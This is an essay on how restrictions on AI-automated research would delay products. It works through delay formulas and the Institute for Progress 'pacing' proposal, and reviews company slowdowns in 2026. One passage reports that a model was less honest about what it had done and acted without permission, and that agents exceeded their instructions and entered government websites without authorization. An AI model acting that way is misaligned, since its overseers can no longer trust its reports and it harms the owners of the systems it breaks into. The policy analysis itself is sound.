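METR estimated that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. Suppose progress in general has also doubled in speed, so the next big improvement takes 12 months instead of 24. A rule that removes 80% of the extra speed would cut the pace from 2 to 1.2 times the old one, and the improvement would take 24 / 1.2 = 20 months. Customers would get it eight months later than without the rule, but four months sooner than if progress had never accelerated.

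In general,

new time = old time × a / (1 + (1 − r) × (a − 1)),

where a is the pace without the rule, as a multiple of the old pace, and r is the share of the extra speed that the rule removes. The table gives the new time for an improvement that would have taken 12 months.

| Pace without the rule | Rule removes 50% | Rule removes 80% | Rule removes 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 13.6 months | 14.7 months | 15.6 months |
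| 2 | 16 months | 20 months | 24 months |
| 3 | 18 months | 25.7 months | 36 months |
| 10 | 21.8 months | 42.9 months | 120 months |

METR would not have been surprised if the true figure for Anthropic were 1.3 or 3, so the delay from removing 80% of the extra speed could be under three months or more than a year. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the extra speed, so only a rule that stopped all automated research would remove that much. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half, in which case even a complete ban would delay the improvement by less than four months. A rule that only required human approval for large experiments would presumably delay it even less.

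The formula may overstate the delay because of two assumptions. It treats all 12 months as research. If three of them go to testing and preparing the release, which the rule doesn't affect, the total is 18 months instead of 20. It also assumes that the rule stays in force throughout. At these speeds, each month under the rule delays the improvement by 0.4 months, so a six-month restriction would delay it by about ten weeks.

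The company might also have slowed down without any law. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who expects progress to be "increasingly" limited by how much confidence companies have in their monitoring. If such caution alone had cut the pace to 1.5, the improvement would have taken 16 months, and the rule would have caused only four of the eight months of delay.

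Another assumption in the formula, that the pace never falls below its old level, makes the delay look too short. IFP points out that automation might only keep the present trend going, because of limited computing power or diminishing returns to research. If ideas are getting harder to find and agents are making up the difference, a company that lost its agents could end up slower than before it had them. At 0.8 times the old pace, the 12-month improvement would take 30 months.

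Existing products would keep improving in the meantime. If the pace of research fell from 2 to 1.2 and growth in METR's time horizons slowed in proportion, the doubling time would rise from 3.6 months to six. Over a year, the length of task the best public agents could handle would grow from about 40 hours to about 160 with the rule, and to about 400 without it.

They might also buy them from someone else. IFP estimates that American companies lead Chinese ones by only about eight months, the same as the delay in the main example. If the rule covered only American companies and their Chinese rivals kept to their present schedule, both would reach the same level at about the same time. But the rivals would probably slow down somewhat too, to the extent they learn from American models.

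### The Institute for Progress proposal

IFP's August 2026 report proposes a way for customers to benefit from this delay. Under its plan for "pacing", a company that crossed an agreed threshold for risky automated research would get incentives to move staff and computing power to other work. That work could be serving customers and building new applications, or research that makes further automation safer, including defenses for society at large.

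CAISI would write the guidelines, with advice from American and foreign AI companies, chipmakers and outside evaluators. Besides thresholds, the guidelines would cover how closely people must oversee automated research, which lines of research are less risky, and how to divide resources between capabilities and safety. They would also cover how to move researchers and chips while keeping the companies commercially viable. IFP wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year. Crossing a threshold would trigger only "consideration" of a shift, so the guidelines would not automatically bind anyone.

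IFP wants any policy adopted now to meet five criteria:

- It targets only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm.
- It slows the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speeds it up.
- It costs little, or has other clear benefits, if the risks turn out to be small.
- It does not systematically disadvantage more cautious companies and countries.
- It does not create a regulator that someone is likely to misuse.

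A task list enforced by sellers does badly on the second criterion because it takes abilities away from people who already use them. Rules on internal deployment or experiment compute do much better on that criterion, but they fail the fourth if only one country adopts them.

The report suggests a few possible thresholds, purely as illustrations: a limit on how fast models improve from version to version, an AI system that finds an efficient way to break a major encryption standard, one that helps make a biological weapon cheaply, and incidents in which misbehaving models cause a certain amount of harm. Only the first measures research. A company could cross the encryption threshold with a model that people had developed entirely by hand. Moving chips into serving customers would then make little sense unless the company served an older model or added strong safeguards.

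#### Whether the shift would spread existing AI faster

Fist and Khan, who co-wrote the report, argue in a guest post on the blog Noahpinion that moving people and chips to applications could lead to inventions in other fields. Their example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins.

Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, with 60,000 running experiments and 40,000 serving customers, and it moves 20,000 from experiments to customers. Its capacity to serve customers rises by half, so it can cut prices or raise usage limits. Experiment compute falls by a third while research labor stays the same, so research would slow by about 17% under the formula Tadepalli used. An improvement that took 12 months would take about 14.4 months. Many business customers would accept slower improvement in return for lower prices or higher limits, especially those that now hit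 their limits regularly.

The exchange helps customers less when something other than chips limits them. Anthropic expects major changes even if models stopped improving today, since most of the economy has barely begun to use them. But in its own example, Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software within weeks, and the people responsible could not patch them fast enough. With extra chips, it would have found more flaws for the same people to fix. Extra chips would also do little for a hospital that needs a year to approve new software.

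Companies can already sell more computing power to customers, but they spend so much on experiments because they expect the next model to earn more. Somebody would therefore have to pay for shifting computing power from experiments to customers, and IFP does not specify whether the incentive would be a subsidy, a tax or a legal order. When OpenAI restricted its Astra experiments in August, most of the freed chips went to training other models. The plan would also make coding agents cheaper, with the unwanted side effect of helping start-ups the rule doesn't cover do their own AI research.

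#### What the proposal leaves open

IFP acknowledges that its proposal leaves open which research activities to slow, how best to use the freed resources, whether the government should influence that choice, and how long policymakers have to decide. Anthropic says a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what ends it and who decides disputes, but IFP's proposal deals mainly with the trigger.

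According to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki wants companies to compare models by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, and to agree on shared safety limits. Perplexity is easy to calculate, but it doesn't show whether people or agents did the research. A limit on perplexity would therefore hold back products even at a company that used no agents.

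A restriction would also be hard to enforce, because inspectors cannot yet reliably tell research from customer service. Fist, Khan and colleagues warn in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that without better verification technology, pacing "could become a euphemism for pausing".

One reader of Fist and Khan's post also objected that they want to extend America's lead over China, which seems to require American companies to keep advancing the frontier that the plan would slow. Fist and Khan reply that a longer lead gives more time to manage the risks. They would gain much of that extra lead by tightening controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, which slows China without speeding up anyone else. A company deciding whether to slow down would still worry that the lead might not last.

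The plan would not necessarily leave customers worse off than they are today. IFP mainly worries about a future in which leaps like the one to Mythos come every week or every day, and thinks a restricted pace could still be much faster than the current one. In the delay table, if automation made progress 10 times as fast and a rule removed 80% of the extra speed, progress would still be 2.8 times as fast as before, which is faster than METR's estimate of Anthropic's current pace.

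### What companies have accepted so far

OpenAI has delayed both research and products in 2026. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on August 7 the company said it would slow development of its Astra model until it had the right safeguards. Later that month, OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to frontier research. It still began selling the model as GPT-6 Astra in early September, so customers did not have to wait long.

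Its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, was due to appear in ChatGPT and Codex in October, but OpenAI scrapped the release on September 28, according to the Wall Street Journal report *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026). The model was better than earlier ones at finishing hard tasks alone, but it was less honest about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. A business that gives an agent access to its customer database has its own reasons to want those faults fixed first.

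*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) adds that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without authorization. Customers could still use GPT-6 Astra and the smaller Sol and Luna models. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that all three had come out that month. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #195*. Customers therefore waited a month or two longer than OpenAI had planned.

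OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, that its stricter requirements are slowing releases. This is evidence that a frontier company can survive some delay. But OpenAI decided when to stop and when to resume, and withholding one finished model is a much smaller concession than giving up agents in research.

OpenAI's policy statements go further than its actions. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, writes that safety standards should come first if they conflict with capability growth. He also says that nobody should pursue fully autonomous recursive self-improvement until it is safe, and that frontier rules should cover a handful of companies and not start-ups. OpenAI still aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Lehane reconciles this goal with his position by promising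 that the automated researcher would work under human supervision, so a ban on only fully autonomous research would not affect the company's plan.

On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed limits on how far AI's abilities may exceed people's. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents the proposal as a starting point for shared standards. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that companies would need safeguards before each increase in AI's abilities. This would limit the models themselves, and therefore the products built on them, regardless of how much of the research people did.

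Anthropic expects that it would slow down or temporarily pause if reliable ways to check compliance existed and other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Otherwise, it fears, a slowdown could let the least cautious developers catch up and leave everyone less safe. Nobody can yet verify such an agreement, so this conditional offer does not commit Anthropic to any delay today. But it gives other companies and governments something specific to hold Anthropic to if verification improves.

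### Whether the delay is a price or the purpose

Some people support a restriction precisely because it would delay new models. MIRI's researchers want governments to stop frontier development before anyone builds superintelligence. Anthropic holds the milder view that more time to deal with the technology's effects would probably be good if everyone slowed down together. Kahn reports that Pachocki thinks no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and that he hopes voluntary slowdowns become common until the industry has shared standards. People who hold these views can accept the objection's conclusion and still support the restriction. An extra eight months would give companies time to repair their monitoring and software maintainers time to patch the vulnerabilities the last model found.

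Opponents reply that a bill with a narrow title can still have broad effects. A hospital that has never trained a model would wait as long for a better one as it would under a declared slowdown of all AI. Fist and Khan call slowing the frontier a drastic step because better AI could bring new cures and abundant robotic labor. Delaying the next model would also harm safety by delaying the next defensive tool. The strongest argument Pachocki sees for training much smarter models quickly is that defenders will need them.

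The opponents are right that the delay would reach everyone, and a legislator who promises that commercial AI will be unaffected promises too much. But "a general ban in disguise" overstates the restriction's effect. A general ban would stop new frontier models altogether, as the draft treaty's limits would. In the main example, customers keep the agents they have and the next improvement arrives in 20 months. Politicians may also choose something broader if they have no narrow rule available. IFP fears a ban on new data centers, which would deprive both customers and researchers of computing power, and reports that New York has already paused permits for the largest ones.

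The disagreement gets harder to settle as automation advances. If agents speed up research by only 30%, banning them entirely would delay a year's improvement by less than four months, and there would be little acceleration to fear. If they make research ten times as fast, the same ban would delay that improvement by nine years. Opponents would object to losing nine years of medicines and tools, while supporters would worry about a decade of changes arriving in one year, before anyone had time to prepare.
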